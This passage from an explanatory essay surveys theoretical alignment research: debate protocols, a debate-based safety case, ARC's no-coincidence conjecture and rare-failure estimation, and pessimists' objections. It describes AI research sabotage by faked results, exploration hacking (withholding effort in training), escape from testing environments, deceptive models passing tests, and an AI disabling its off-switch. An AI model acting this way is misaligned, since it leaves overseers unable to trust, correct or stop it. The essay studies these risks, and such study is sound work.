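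This protocol also solves a problem that the 2018 paper left open. If a debate is about a random process, Alice could describe 1,000 coin tosses that all come up heads. Each toss is plausible on its own, so Bob has no single step to attack. In the 2023 protocol, Alice and Bob each supply a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the numbers and keep only the fractional part. As long as one of them chooses at random, the result is random, so Alice can't pick the outcomes.

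The guarantee depends on how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in the individual judgements, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure with a number K. If the probability of each judgement changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K percentage points. The number of human judgements required grows with K<sup>2</sup>, but not with the length of the argument.

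That number can still be enormous. If K is 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million human judgements to settle one dispute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also used a computer to check a version of the proof with different constants, and a practical system would presumably accept less certainty. But the protocol is another example of a method that can be efficient in theory and far from efficient in practice.

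Their motivating example is a legal contract, in which a single misplaced comma can cost millions. The basic protocol handles contracts well if people always agree about whether a clause is correct, but contracts are about the worst case if their judgements vary. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and fails if any one of them is wrong. Adding a 0.1% chance of error to each clause raises the contract's chance of failure from zero to about 63%. K is then around 1,000, and having people read the whole contract would take much less work than using the protocol.

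The protocol also covers only arguments that people could check in full given enough time. A very capable AI might reach correct conclusions in ways that nobody could write out as a series of simple steps. Even when the AI could write out every step, doing so would lose the main advantage of the 2018 game, in which the players explore only the part of the argument they disagree about.

### Making the prover find the error

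Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, goes back to breaking questions into smaller ones. Its main innovation is that Bob no longer has to find the flaw in Alice's argument. He only has to say how likely each part is to be true, and Alice has to show that he's wrong:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the question into a few subclaims that together determine the answer.
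3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. Alice chooses a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. She breaks that subclaim into smaller ones, and they continue until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly.

In each round, Alice earns a reward if Bob's new probabilities contradict his previous one in the direction she predicted, and receives a penalty if they contradict it in the other direction. In the last round, the human judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities.

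This changes the debate about the 600-digit number. Alice says that none of ten ranges contains a factor. Bob is sure the number isn't prime, so he might say that exactly one of her ten statements is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each statement a 90% chance of being true. To earn much, Alice would have to find a statement for which 90% is badly wrong, but she doesn't know where the factor is either. She will probably choose a range with no factor in it, where Bob's probability is off by only 10 percentage points. If she uses the same trick in the next round, his probability will be off by about one point.

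Bob has to give probabilities for combinations of statements because separate probabilities could contradict his own view. If the ten statements were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, there would be a 35% chance that all ten were true and x was prime.

An honest Alice can also beat a dishonest Bob. If he gives a true claim a probability of 10%, she says it is too low. He can stay consistent for a while by giving false probabilities for the subclaims too, but a person judges the last subclaim. The rewards grow each round, so Alice gains more when she catches him than she lost earlier.

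Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two bounds on Alice's payoff in a debate of depth d, where ρ (rho) measures how fragile the argument is. If Alice always knows and tells the truth, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>, whatever Bob does. If she is right only 90% of the time, Bob has a strategy that holds her average payoff to at most 0.9/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> plus a small error term. Training that rewards Alice for winning should therefore push her towards the truth, as long as Bob is good enough.

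The proof that a good enough Bob exists does not give a practical way to build him. It starts with a Bob who knows nothing, then repeatedly corrects whichever of his mistakes Alice could best exploit. Each correction requires true answers that nobody could compute in a reasonable time, so nobody can run this procedure, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. The proof shows that the finished Bob would need only moderately more computing power than Alice, but not that ordinary training would produce him. How much more he needs depends on how many subclaims Alice uses at a time. His work is multiplied by 2<sup>3q</sup> for q subclaims, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

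### Fragile arguments

The guarantee for an honest Alice requires her argument to be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by at most ε, his probability for the conclusion must be off by at most ρε.

Suppose six studies have tested a drug, and the question is whether most of them found that it works. If all six did, at least three would have to be wrong for the conclusion to be false. Bob could say that three are wrong without knowing which three, so he has 50% doubt in each study and 100% doubt in the conclusion. The second doubt is twice the first, so ρ is 2. A mathematical proof with six steps is much more fragile, because Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong. He then needs only about 17% doubt in each step to reject the whole proof.

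| Argument with six parts | Doubt about each part that is enough to overturn the conclusion | ρ | Debates needed for a useful training signal, at a depth of six (ρ<sup>6</sup>, ignoring constants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most studies find that the drug works, and all six do | 50% | 2 | 64 |
| Most studies find that the drug works, and four of the six do | 25% about each of the four | 4 | 4,096 |
| A proof in which all six steps have to be right | About 17% | 6 | 46,656 |

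If the designers choose a low ρ and the only argument Alice can find is more fragile than ρ allows, she may lose even though she's right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, because Bob can still stop false arguments. But a protocol that rejects too many true answers isn't much use, and it would give companies a reason to train their models some other way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using proof-checking software for mathematical claims and debate for questions that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Nobody knows how many important questions fit neatly into one of these groups.

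According to a July 2026 revision, an earlier version of the theorem contained an error caused by the way it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are now co-authors, found and fixed the error. Li works in Austin with support from Aaronson's grant, so the grant has helped debate theory even though Aaronson hasn't published a debate protocol of his own. The revision lists Irving at an organisation called Resolution, with a note that he did the work while at UK AISI.

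### What the experiments found

Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment in 2018 with images of handwritten digits. They trained a neural network judge to recognise a digit from a few random pixels of the pen strokes. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. Two debaters who could see the whole image named different digits, only one of them correct, and took turns revealing pixels to the judge.

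The honest debater won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four, even though the researchers counted an image as a win for the liar if any of the nine possible false digits would have fooled the judge. In these games, the liar had to name its digit in advance. When it could change its answer during the game, the honest debater's success rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

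Successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because the debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the pen strokes. If the liar called a 5 an 8, the honest debater couldn't point to the gap where the rest of the 8 should have been. Small details in the rules of a debate can help a liar win.

The experiment shows that two opposing experts can give a judge much better evidence than a random sample would. But nobody trained the debaters, so it doesn't show that debate makes an AI honest. A search program chose each move by simulating 10,000 continuations, and the researchers decided in advance which debater would lie. The debaters also couldn't lie about the pixels themselves.

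*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) summarises later experiments, up to 2024, that used language. Studies led by Julian Michael, Akbir Khan and Samuel Arnesen found that debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked. Most of the experiments used QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts, and short debates that didn't break questions down very far. Studies led by Alicia Parrish and Zachary Kenton, where the gap in information was small or absent, did not find the same gain in accuracy.

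In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested giving debaters extra information as a substitute for superior intelligence, because AI systems were still weaker than people at most tasks. A debater who has read a text can quote the passage that settles the question. An AI that reasons better than its judge may have no evidence that is so easy to show, which is a problem for the hope that debate will let weak judges check stronger systems. Buhl and colleagues still listed as open questions whether obfuscated arguments would appear in practice as the theory predicts, and whether training would lead models to debate well.

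### Does debate need a definition of "nice"?

Aaronson objects that theorems like IP = PSPACE apply only to claims in mathematical form, and that formalising "this AI will be nice" may be most of the problem. He still hopes something exciting will come of debate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues offered a way around this two years before his talk. They treat human judgement as a black box that the players and the judge can question, so nobody has to write down how it works. Alice and Bob argue about what a person would say about each step, and a person then judges the step they disagree on. A company could use this to train a model to write good contracts without defining what makes a contract good.

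A single untrusted prover wouldn't be enough here. The standard proof of IP = PSPACE turns a claim into equations, and the verifier catches lies by testing those equations at random values. If the claim depends on a black box instead of a full definition, there are no equations to test, and the theorem no longer holds in general. Adding an opponent who can point to the false step solves this.

This is a good answer to part of Aaronson's objection. It replaces "Is this plan good?" with "Would people accept every step of the argument that it's good, if they had time to check them all?" Researchers can prove theorems about the second question, but the theorems don't close the specification gap, because people may misjudge some of the steps. Occasional random mistakes should average out over many debates, but if people consistently fall for a certain kind of argument, training will reward the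 AI for using it.

The answer works less well for Aaronson's own example, because "this AI will be nice" is a prediction about how a system will behave. Suppose two AI systems debate whether a third will be nice after its release. They may end up disagreeing about how a neural network with billions of parameters will behave in a situation that has never occurred. The protocol relies on a person's judgement, and people can't judge that reliably. It's easier to debate one answer or action at a time, but people then need some other reason to expect good behaviour when nobody is checking.

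### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI sketched one in May 2025 to find out what debate would have to achieve. They imagine a slightly superhuman AI that does research inside an AI company. It works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, does what would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back a paper. The company then resets the datacentre. The main danger they consider is that the AI sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

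Their argument has four main parts. Training has taught the AI to play the debate game well, playing well means giving mostly correct answers, the AI stays this accurate while in use, and the few remaining errors can't add up to a disaster. Each part depends on further premises, and theorists have proved only some of them:

| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| Debaters with limited computing power can play the game well | Proved on paper for prover-estimator debate, under its assumptions |
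| Good play leads to mostly correct answers | Proved on paper, if Alice can answer all her own subclaims, her arguments are stable and the human judgements are right |
| The arguments that matter in AI research are stable | Open |
| Breaking a question down completely would lead people to the truth | Open; some good research judgement may be impossible to justify step by step |
| People judge the final claims without consistent bias | Empirical; researchers could test judges on questions with known answers, but the results might not apply to other questions |
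| Ordinary training finds good play | Open; the existing evidence comes from much simpler games |
| The AI doesn't hold back during training | Open; nobody has a reliable way to check |
| The error rate stays low during use | Depends on continuing to train the AI on debates about its work |
| A small number of errors can't cause a disaster | Depends on the setting, and on how well people have anticipated possible attacks |

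The AI might hold back, which Buhl and colleagues call a major gap. It might be able to make an argument that would win debates but withhold it so that people don't learn about it. Training can reinforce only what a model tries, so the model could keep losing those debates without changing. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to detect it, including examining the network's internal workings, but they don't yet know how to rule it out.

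The argument about errors doesn't require the AI to have good intentions. Even if every mistake is as harmful as possible, the AI can't carry out sabotage if it makes too few of them. Suppose sabotage takes 50 bad actions, and the AI performs 10,000 actions before the next reset. An error rate of 0.1% would allow about 10 bad actions, which is too few, but a rate of 1% would allow about 100. The calculation fails if one action can do serious damage, or if the AI can continue a plan after a reset.

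It also fails if the AI can escape. Buhl and colleagues identify this as a separate threat but don't analyze it in detail. The threat looks less hypothetical now than in May 2025, because AI systems broke out of their testing environments in 2026.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody could yet make a strong safety argument along these lines. They also expect the most dangerous superhuman systems to work in settings where a few bad actions could be catastrophic, and their sketch doesn't cover such settings. They hope people could use earlier systems, under tight restrictions, to do the alignment research that later ones will require. If so, debate would reduce the risk of extinction mainly through discoveries those earlier systems have yet to make.

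## Proving what a neural network will never do

A safety case built on debate can tolerate a few errors only if none of them is disastrous on its own. To rule out a disastrous error, a developer needs to know about behaviour that tests would almost never reveal. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million random tests would have a 99.9% chance of missing it, but the model would probably do it at least once while handling billions of requests.

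It is hard, in general, to prove that a neural network will never produce a particular output. Aaronson pointed out in his October 2025 talk that it is NP-hard to determine whether any input makes a given network output 1, so an efficient method that worked on every network would show that P = NP, which very few complexity theorists expect. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit that Christiano founded, is working on an approach between testing and proof. Its researchers want to estimate from a network's weights how often the network will fail.

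Work on this problem started from the danger that worries pessimists, whereas Aaronson chose watermarking because he was looking for something theory could help with. *Returning to ARC* warns that a smart enough AI could drift into ambitious long-term goals, and that further training might then make it smarter without correcting those goals. If so, rewarding good behaviour wouldn't help, because the AI would already be behaving well whenever anyone checked.

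### Calculating a failure rate

The plan in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts with a "catastrophe detector", an AI system that labels each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. Developers would search for the inputs most likely to set it off and train the model to avoid catastrophe on them. To do this, they need to know how likely a catastrophe is, but they can learn almost nothing about that from random samples when the probability is tiny.

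Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once, and each holds on one input in a million. If the structure of the model and the detector shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10<sup>−18</sup>. Measuring that probability by sampling would take about 10<sup>18</sup> runs, but measuring the three conditions separately would take only about three million. The calculation depends on getting the structure right. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

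Most researchers who study the inside of neural networks want explanations that people can understand. ARC only needs explanations that an algorithm can use to produce an accurate estimate, even if they are as large as the network and just as unreadable.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

This plan assumes that an explanation always exists. ARC bases this assumption on a proposal by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect there to be a reason, even if nobody could prove it.

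Christiano turned this into a question that complexity theorists could work on. In Aaronson's version, a neural network takes 2n bits as input and produces n numbers. If all n numbers are negative, the output represents "kill all humans". In a network with random weights, each number is as likely to be negative as positive.

If n is 10, there are 2<sup>20</sup> inputs, or about a million. Each has a 2<sup>−10</sup> chance of an all-negative output, so a random network should have about 1,024 of them. If the outputs for different inputs were independent, the chance of having none at all would be

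(1 − 2<sup>−10</sup>)<sup>2<sup>20</sup></sup> ≈ e<sup>−1024</sup>,

which is less than 1 in 10<sup>444</sup>. If someone found a network with no all-negative outputs, they would suspect that something about its weights was responsible.

It's easy to prove that a network can fail, because one bad input is enough. The conjecture is about proving the opposite. It holds that there is an efficient checking program, which reads the network's weights and a short certificate, such that:

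- for every network with no all-negative outputs, there is a certificate that the program accepts;
- for at least 99% of random networks, there is no certificate that the program accepts.

"Short" rules out a list of all the outputs, since the list would grow exponentially with n.

The conjecture is much weaker with 99% than it would be with 100%. ARC first stated it for circuits instead of networks, and requiring 100% in that version would make it equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Because the checker may be wrong about up to 1% of random networks, an accepted certificate doesn't prove that the network never fails. But hardly any random networks have the property by chance, so the checker has plenty of room for error.

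### The original version

Eric Neyman, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), presented the conjecture in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). ARC's first attempt used ordinary random circuits, and the coincidence was that a circuit output 1 on every input. This had two flaws. Many deep random circuits give the same output whatever the input, so the coincidence wasn't surprising. A checker could also do well without any certificate by trying the circuit on a few random inputs.

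They fixed the second flaw by choosing a failure too rare to find by sampling, and the first by switching to reversible circuits. In a reversible circuit, every gate can run backwards, so two different inputs never lead to the same output. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The arithmetic is the same as for networks:

| | Neural network | Reversible circuit |
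|---|---|---|
| Inputs that could fail | All 2<sup>2n</sup> | The 2<sup>2n</sup> that end in n zeros |
| Failure | All n outputs are negative | The output ends in n zeros |
| Chance of failure on each | 2<sup>−n</sup> | About 2<sup>−n</sup> |
| Failures expected if n is 10 | About 1,024 | About 1,024 |

Some circuits avoid failure for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns n zeros into n ones.

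Others could avoid it by luck, because there are so many circuits. Jacob Hilton of ARC explains that the principle allows for this. If something should happen in 1% of about 1,000 possibilities, about ten occurrences need no explanation. In ARC's suggested design, a circuit has n<sup>2</sup> layers of n gates. For n = 10, this allows more than 2<sup>20,000</sup> circuits, and the odds against each having the property by luck are only about 2<sup>1,500</sup> to 1, so many should have it. For n = 20, there are about 2<sup>190,000</sup> circuits, but the odds against each are about 2<sup>1,500,000</sup> to 1, so none should have it by luck. The conjecture is therefore about large circuits.

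### Is there always a reason?

The evidence for the conjecture is mostly the intuition behind Gowers's principle. Researchers at ARC have also experimented with small reversible circuits. Neyman reports that when they generated circuits with the property using a method a commenter had suggested, it was immediately clear why the circuits had it. This is weak evidence about large circuits, which have more room for something nobody can understand.

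Aaronson is sceptical of the principle, and suspects that a network with the property might by default have it for a "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". The blogger awestover, in *refuting NCP*, also expected the principle to fail in general, but to hold for many systems that are easy to compress.

Deliberately scrambled circuits don't necessarily refute the conjecture. Someone could design a circuit that never fails and then scramble it so that nobody could read it. But the conjecture only requires that a certificate exist, and the original design, together with a record of the scrambling, might serve as one. To refute the conjecture, a sceptic would have to show that some circuits have the property without any such history to explain it.

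### Which networks the question makes sense for

ARC used circuits partly because random neural networks are awkward to work with. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), John Dunbar, then an undergraduate at UT Austin, and Aaronson worked out when the question makes sense for networks.

The answer depends on the activation function, σ, which each unit applies to its weighted sum before passing the result on. Suppose two inputs produce uncorrelated signals at one layer of a wide random network, with the weights scaled so that signals neither grow nor shrink. At the next layer, their correlation is

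(average of σ)<sup>2</sup> / (average of σ<sup>2</sup>),

where both averages are over a standard bell curve. The most common activation function is ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero. Its average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and the average of its square is 1/2, so the correlation jumps from 0 to about 0.32. It rises to about 0.49 after another layer and 0.60 after a third, and keeps approaching 1.

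A very deep random ReLU network therefore gives almost the same output for every input. With ten outputs, about one network in 1,024 would fail on nearly all of the million inputs. The rest would fail on none, so never failing would be normal and there would be no coincidence to explain.

Dunbar and Aaronson prove that correlations die out with depth if and only if the activation function is nonlinear and has an average of zero. The function tanh, an S-shaped curve centred on zero, meets this condition. ReLU meets it after a small correction:

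σ(z) = ReLU(z) − 1/√(2π).

Aaronson's blog mistakenly gives the constant as 1/√π, which would leave an average of about −0.17, and the correlations would never disappear. With the correct constant, a small correlation shrinks by about 27% at each layer, so only around 5% remains after ten layers.

The paper's formal conjecture mistakenly gives the network n input bits instead of 2n. If n is 10, a random network would then have only about one all-negative output on average, and about 37% of random networks would have none. No checker could accept all of those and still reject 99% of random networks. The version in Aaronson's talk doesn't have this problem.

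The theorem is also limited because it relies on an approximation for very wide networks, and the width generally has to grow exponentially with depth. It also guarantees less independence between outputs than other researchers have proved for reversible circuits. The figure of 1 in 10<sup>444</sup> assumes full independence. If we knew that each pair of outputs was independent but not whether larger groups were, a standard inequality would guarantee only that the chance of no failures is below about 1 in 1,000. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true, but they have made it possible to ask the question about networks, which are closer to real AI systems than circuits are.

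### Estimating without sampling

In 2025, while the conjecture remained open, ARC turned to a more practical question. It asked whether an algorithm that works from a network's weights can estimate the network's average output at least as well as random sampling, using the same amount of computation. ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the claim that this is possible for every kind of network, given a short explanation of the network's structure.

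ARC insists that the algorithm be "mechanistic", a word it has not formally defined. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs, out of 2<sup>n</sup> possible inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1 for the average output. A mechanistic algorithm whose estimate was otherwise 0 would raise it only to 100/2<sup>n</sup>, unless the network's structure gave a reason to treat the 100 inputs as typical. This is the right kind of caution for an AI that might behave well only on inputs people are likely to test, though it seems perverse for an ordinary program.

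In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) achieved this for simple networks with random weights. MLPs, or multilayer perceptrons, are networks in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. The method starts with a statistical description of the inputs and works out, layer by layer, how the weights and activation functions change it, without running any input through the network. The description includes the average signal in each unit and how the signals vary together. More detailed versions add higher-order statistics, which measure how far the signals depart from a bell curve.

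Wu and colleagues prove that, for a network of fixed depth and n units wide, their best algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to n if the required error is small enough. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, but their experiments used ReLU. With networks 256 units wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In the current code, a small share of the operations takes most of the time, so the advantage in running time may be smaller.

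The results for rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues changed the end of the network so that its average output equaled the probability of an unusual event. They gave their algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 samples would need. For events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000, its typical error was under 30%, whereas 5,695 samples would have a 99% chance of including no such event. The algorithm beat every alternative they tested until the probability fell to nearly 1 in 57 million.

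The method also trained a small network to imitate a larger random one, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training does. If the method became good enough, developers could use it to train a model to avoid a disaster that had never come up during training.

This result is progress on the problem ARC cares about, but it covers only the easiest case. A random network hasn't been trained, so it can't have learned to deceive anyone. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the "base case" of a proof by induction and predicts that the "inductive step" of handling training will be much more difficult. Even for random networks, Wu and colleagues don't know whether their approach can match sampling when the network is very deep or narrow. In 2026, ARC launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks.

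Mike Winer is the physicist whose move to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) Aaronson recommended as an example. His *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026) describes how much is still missing from ARC's approach. ARC hopes to watch a model during training, record each new structure as it forms, and use the record to improve the estimates. This would also help against scrambling. But Winer admits that ARC doesn't fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type", and he would regard continued failure as a major warning sign. The team has also done little concrete work on realistic inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot.

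Even if ARC completely solved the estimation problem, the plan would still need a mathematical definition of good behaviour, which Winer calls the most neglected part of the agenda. In the no-coincidence conjecture, theorists could simply define a disaster as an all-negative output. For a real model, the definition would have to come from the catastrophe detector, and a model smarter than the detector might fool it. An accurate estimate of how often the detector raises the alarm would then be a poor guide to how often the model causes harm.

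### If someone settles the conjecture

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or refutation of the no-coincidence conjecture. The closest result is in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, which shows that, under an extra assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture would imply much stronger ones.

An AI system might settle this problem before a person does. *Low-Norm Nullstellensatz Hypothesis for the AND Code is False* (Jin, 2026) refutes another recent conjecture in theoretical computer science and credits ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with the core idea. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has relayed a startup's claim that its AI system proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by Aaronson and Andris Ambainis. According to the startup, proof-checking software accepted the proof. Open problems in this field may not stay open for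 long, so this one's having lasted since 2025 isn't much evidence that it's hard.

The conjecture may have no proof, though. Neyman suspects that if it is true, it doesn't follow from the standard axioms of mathematics. A proof would have to rule out that some large circuit has the property by chance, and showing that this is extremely unlikely wouldn't be enough. If there is no proof, the best anyone could do is build a checker that seems to work and that nobody can defeat.

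Even a proof would show only that certificates exist, and a developer would still have to find one for her own model. ARC proposes building the explanation alongside the model during training. It thinks this might take about as much computing as the training, and says that avoiding catastrophe would easily justify it. Companies may not agree, since OpenAI declined to use a watermark that would have been far less of a burden.

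If the conjecture were proved false, Neyman says that ARC might lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change direction. Dunbar and Aaronson go further, writing that this would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that we should expect them inside AI models. That seems too strong, because a refutation might involve only a few strange circuits that no training process would ever produce. It would be much more worrying if someone showed that ordinary training regularly produces networks whose good behaviour has no explanation that even an algorithm could check. Developers would then have little choice but to rely on tests, which a deceptive AI could pass.

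## Whether the solved problems leave out the central difficulty

Pessimists reply that nothing theorists have solved so far shows how to build a very capable AI that won't turn on people. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this case at length in the institute's *AGI Ruin*, a list of more than 30 reasons to expect disaster.

His standard for success is lower than people tend to assume. He would settle for an AI that can carry out one enormous engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He doesn't ask for a proof of safety, or for an AI that shares human values exactly. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that turned out to work. He expects them to fail because they don't have that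 textbook and can't learn from a mistake that kills everyone.

So it's no use telling him that proofs give more certainty than experiments. His complaint is that the field works on the wrong problems. Critics who say this have at least four different problems in mind:

- specification, or saying formally what people want from an AI;
- generalisation, or getting an AI that behaves well in training to keep doing so in situations unlike any it has met;
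- opposition, where a capable AI works against the people checking it and they get no second try;
- adoption, or getting companies to use a remedy once someone has found it.

Critics disagree about which difficulty matters most. Aaronson wonders whether specification is 90% of the problem, but Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, says in *A central AI alignment problem* that working out how to aim an AI at anything is harder than working out where to aim it. A theorem could therefore make real progress on what one critic considers central without making another more optimistic.

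### Saying what people want

Every safety theorem is about a mathematical object, such as a keyed function or a game between two players. The theorem supports a conclusion about safety only if that object matches the part of the world people care about. Any mismatch between the two is the specification gap in its general form, and more proofs can't close it because that part of the world isn't a mathematical object.

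All four technical cases have a gap between the formal result and the real problem. Some watermarks use codes that survive random damage, but students don't edit text at random. The cosine backdoor was provably hidden, but its key was useless. Debate can establish which steps people would accept, but people accept some bad steps. In the no-coincidence conjecture, the disaster is a row of negative numbers, but real disasters have no such easily recognized pattern.

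Theorists can narrow a gap by writing a better definition, as they did for encryption. But they often learn that a definition is too weak only when somebody gets around it. The power attacks on smart cards exposed one weak definition, and the worthless backdoor key exposed another. Neither failure killed anyone, but if the first sign of a gap is a catastrophe, nobody gets to write the better definition. The gap is tolerable for watermarks, and is frightening mainly when there is no second try.

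The best reply to the specification problem is that people may not need a formal definition of good behaviour. Debate uses human judgement instead of such a definition. OpenAI's Model Spec, a written set of rules for its models, uses ordinary language. Barak, who works on alignment there, counts following such rules as part of doing what people intend, including the rules about whose instructions take priority. He adds that no set of rules can cover every case, so models also need good values to interpret the rules and handle situations nobody foresaw. Yudkowsky's low standard also helps, since "don't kill everyone" leaves less to define than "act on human values".

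Two obstacles remain. The first is that human raters make predictable mistakes. An AI that learned to please them perfectly would learn to exploit those mistakes, including in debates.

The second is that even modest aims can be hard to define. MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an AI that would let people switch it off but wouldn't try to get itself switched off. Suppose an AI values delivering a cup of coffee at 10 points. It can't deliver the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable the switch. The designers could offer it points for being switched off. If they offer 5, it will still resist, and if they offer 15, it will try to provoke them into pressing the switch. If they offer exactly 10, it won't care either way, so it will have no reason to keep the switch working. Aaronson's hidden off-switch would avoid some of these problems because the AI wouldn't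 know the command, but he has no definition of a switch that the AI can't remove.

### Staying good in new situations

Soares, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), separates generalisation from specification with an example in which the only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This goal is easy to define because diamond is carbon atoms bonded in a particular lattice. Soares thinks people still have basically no idea how to build an AI that would keep pursuing it. They could train an AI to make diamond-like things in many training environments, but after a large jump in ability it might do something else. If he's right, a perfect definition of "nice" wouldn't be enough to build an AI that stays nice.

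Aaronson agrees that theory has little to offer here. In his 2025 talk, he describes alignment, from a certain perspective, as a problem of out-of-distribution generalisation, or how a model behaves on inputs unlike its training data. Any model a reputable company releases will already have said in testing that it loves humans and would never help to build a biological weapon. It might mean what it says, or it might say so because it knows that people are testing it. He asks how anyone could begin to tell the difference without theorems that cover prompts unlike those in training.

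The existing theorems, from the 1980s onwards, cover new inputs from the same source as the training data. Suppose a learner chooses from about a million possible rules and finds one that fits 21,000 random examples. There is then at least a 99.9% chance that the rule will be wrong on fewer than 1 in 1,000 new examples from the same source, because a worse rule would almost certainly have made a mistake on at least one of the 21,000.

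If the source of inputs changes, a weaker guarantee still holds as long as the change is limited. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1 in 10,000 inputs in training, and no kind of input is more than 20 times as common after release. The model can then misbehave on at most 20 in 10,000 inputs. But if a situation that never came up in training occurs after release, it is infinitely more common than before, and the calculation gives no limit. A real chance to escape from human control is one such situation, because nobody would give a dangerous AI that chance during training.

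This doesn't mean that the model will misbehave. Models often do well on unfamiliar inputs, and Aaronson would like theorems that explain why. He suggests that the explanation might involve sparsity (relying on only a few features of the input) or a maximum margin principle (favouring rules that keep categories as far apart as possible). Nobody has yet used either idea to prove anything about whether an AI will stay honest.

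Soares and Yudkowsky argue that an AI's goals will generalise badly because failed predictions correct false beliefs but don't correct wrong goals in the same way. If an AI overestimates how much weight a bridge can carry, the bridge will fall and the AI will learn something. But an AI with the wrong goal can keep pursuing it without its predictions ever failing. They therefore expect an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does. Soares uses the term "sharp left turn" for the moment when the abilities carry over but the good behaviour doesn't.

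Their main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that led people to leave more descendants, including a sex drive. *Wonder about the hard parts of the alignment problem* points out that this worked well until people became capable enough to invent condoms. People eventually understood what evolution had selected them for, but that didn't make them care about it.

This is a single example, and an important difference is that AI developers can examine a model, notice that it is starting to pursue an unintended goal, and train it again. During human evolution, nobody inspected brains or changed the selection process when birth rates fell. Soares replies that an AI may gain many of its abilities outside training, much as people get most of their technology from culture rather than from their genes. Correcting the training process then wouldn't affect those abilities, and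 tools for reading the AI's thoughts might stop working as it invents new concepts.

That reply would be stronger if it described what the new abilities consist of. If the AI learns by trial and error after release, developers could monitor that learning as well. If it reasons for longer, they could test whether their tools still work on longer chains of reasoning. Both are definite problems that researchers can work on. A difficulty might be real even if nobody can describe it in any particular case, but researchers can't use it to decide which methods to drop.

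It is also hard to find evidence against the sharp left turn. Soares says that his view doesn't predict much more warning than people have already had, so language models' good answers to ethical questions don't count against it. This is consistent, but it leaves his side with a problem that once put Aaronson off the whole field, which is that researchers without data or a rigorous theory have no way to learn that they are wrong.

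In a comment on Aaronson's 2022 post about the Reform branch of alignment, Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that feedback is scarce and said this is one of the main reasons for pessimism, because people have a terrible record of solving problems without it. He asked how studying the failures of DALL-E, an image generator, could show which methods would work on an AI that might be deceiving its developers. Aaronson's point is a good reason to study existing systems, since they provide the only feedback available, but it doesn't show that this feedback will be enough.

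Two of the four cases come close to the generalisation problem. In Christiano and colleagues' backdoor game, the defender can sometimes judge a single, very unusual input, but only if the trigger is random. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to estimate the probability of failures too rare to sample, but someone still has to specify the range of inputs to consider, and nobody can do that for the situations an AI will meet over the next ten years.

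### When the AI works against the check

Yudkowsky believes that most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the first critical try. He accepts that researchers can learn a lot from weaker systems whose failures they survive, but some problems may not appear in those systems. For example, an AI will seriously consider a plan to overpower its developers only when it expects the plan to work. Researchers could stage a small version of this in the laboratory, but he expects the fixes they found to be narrow and to fail in a system that thinks very differently.

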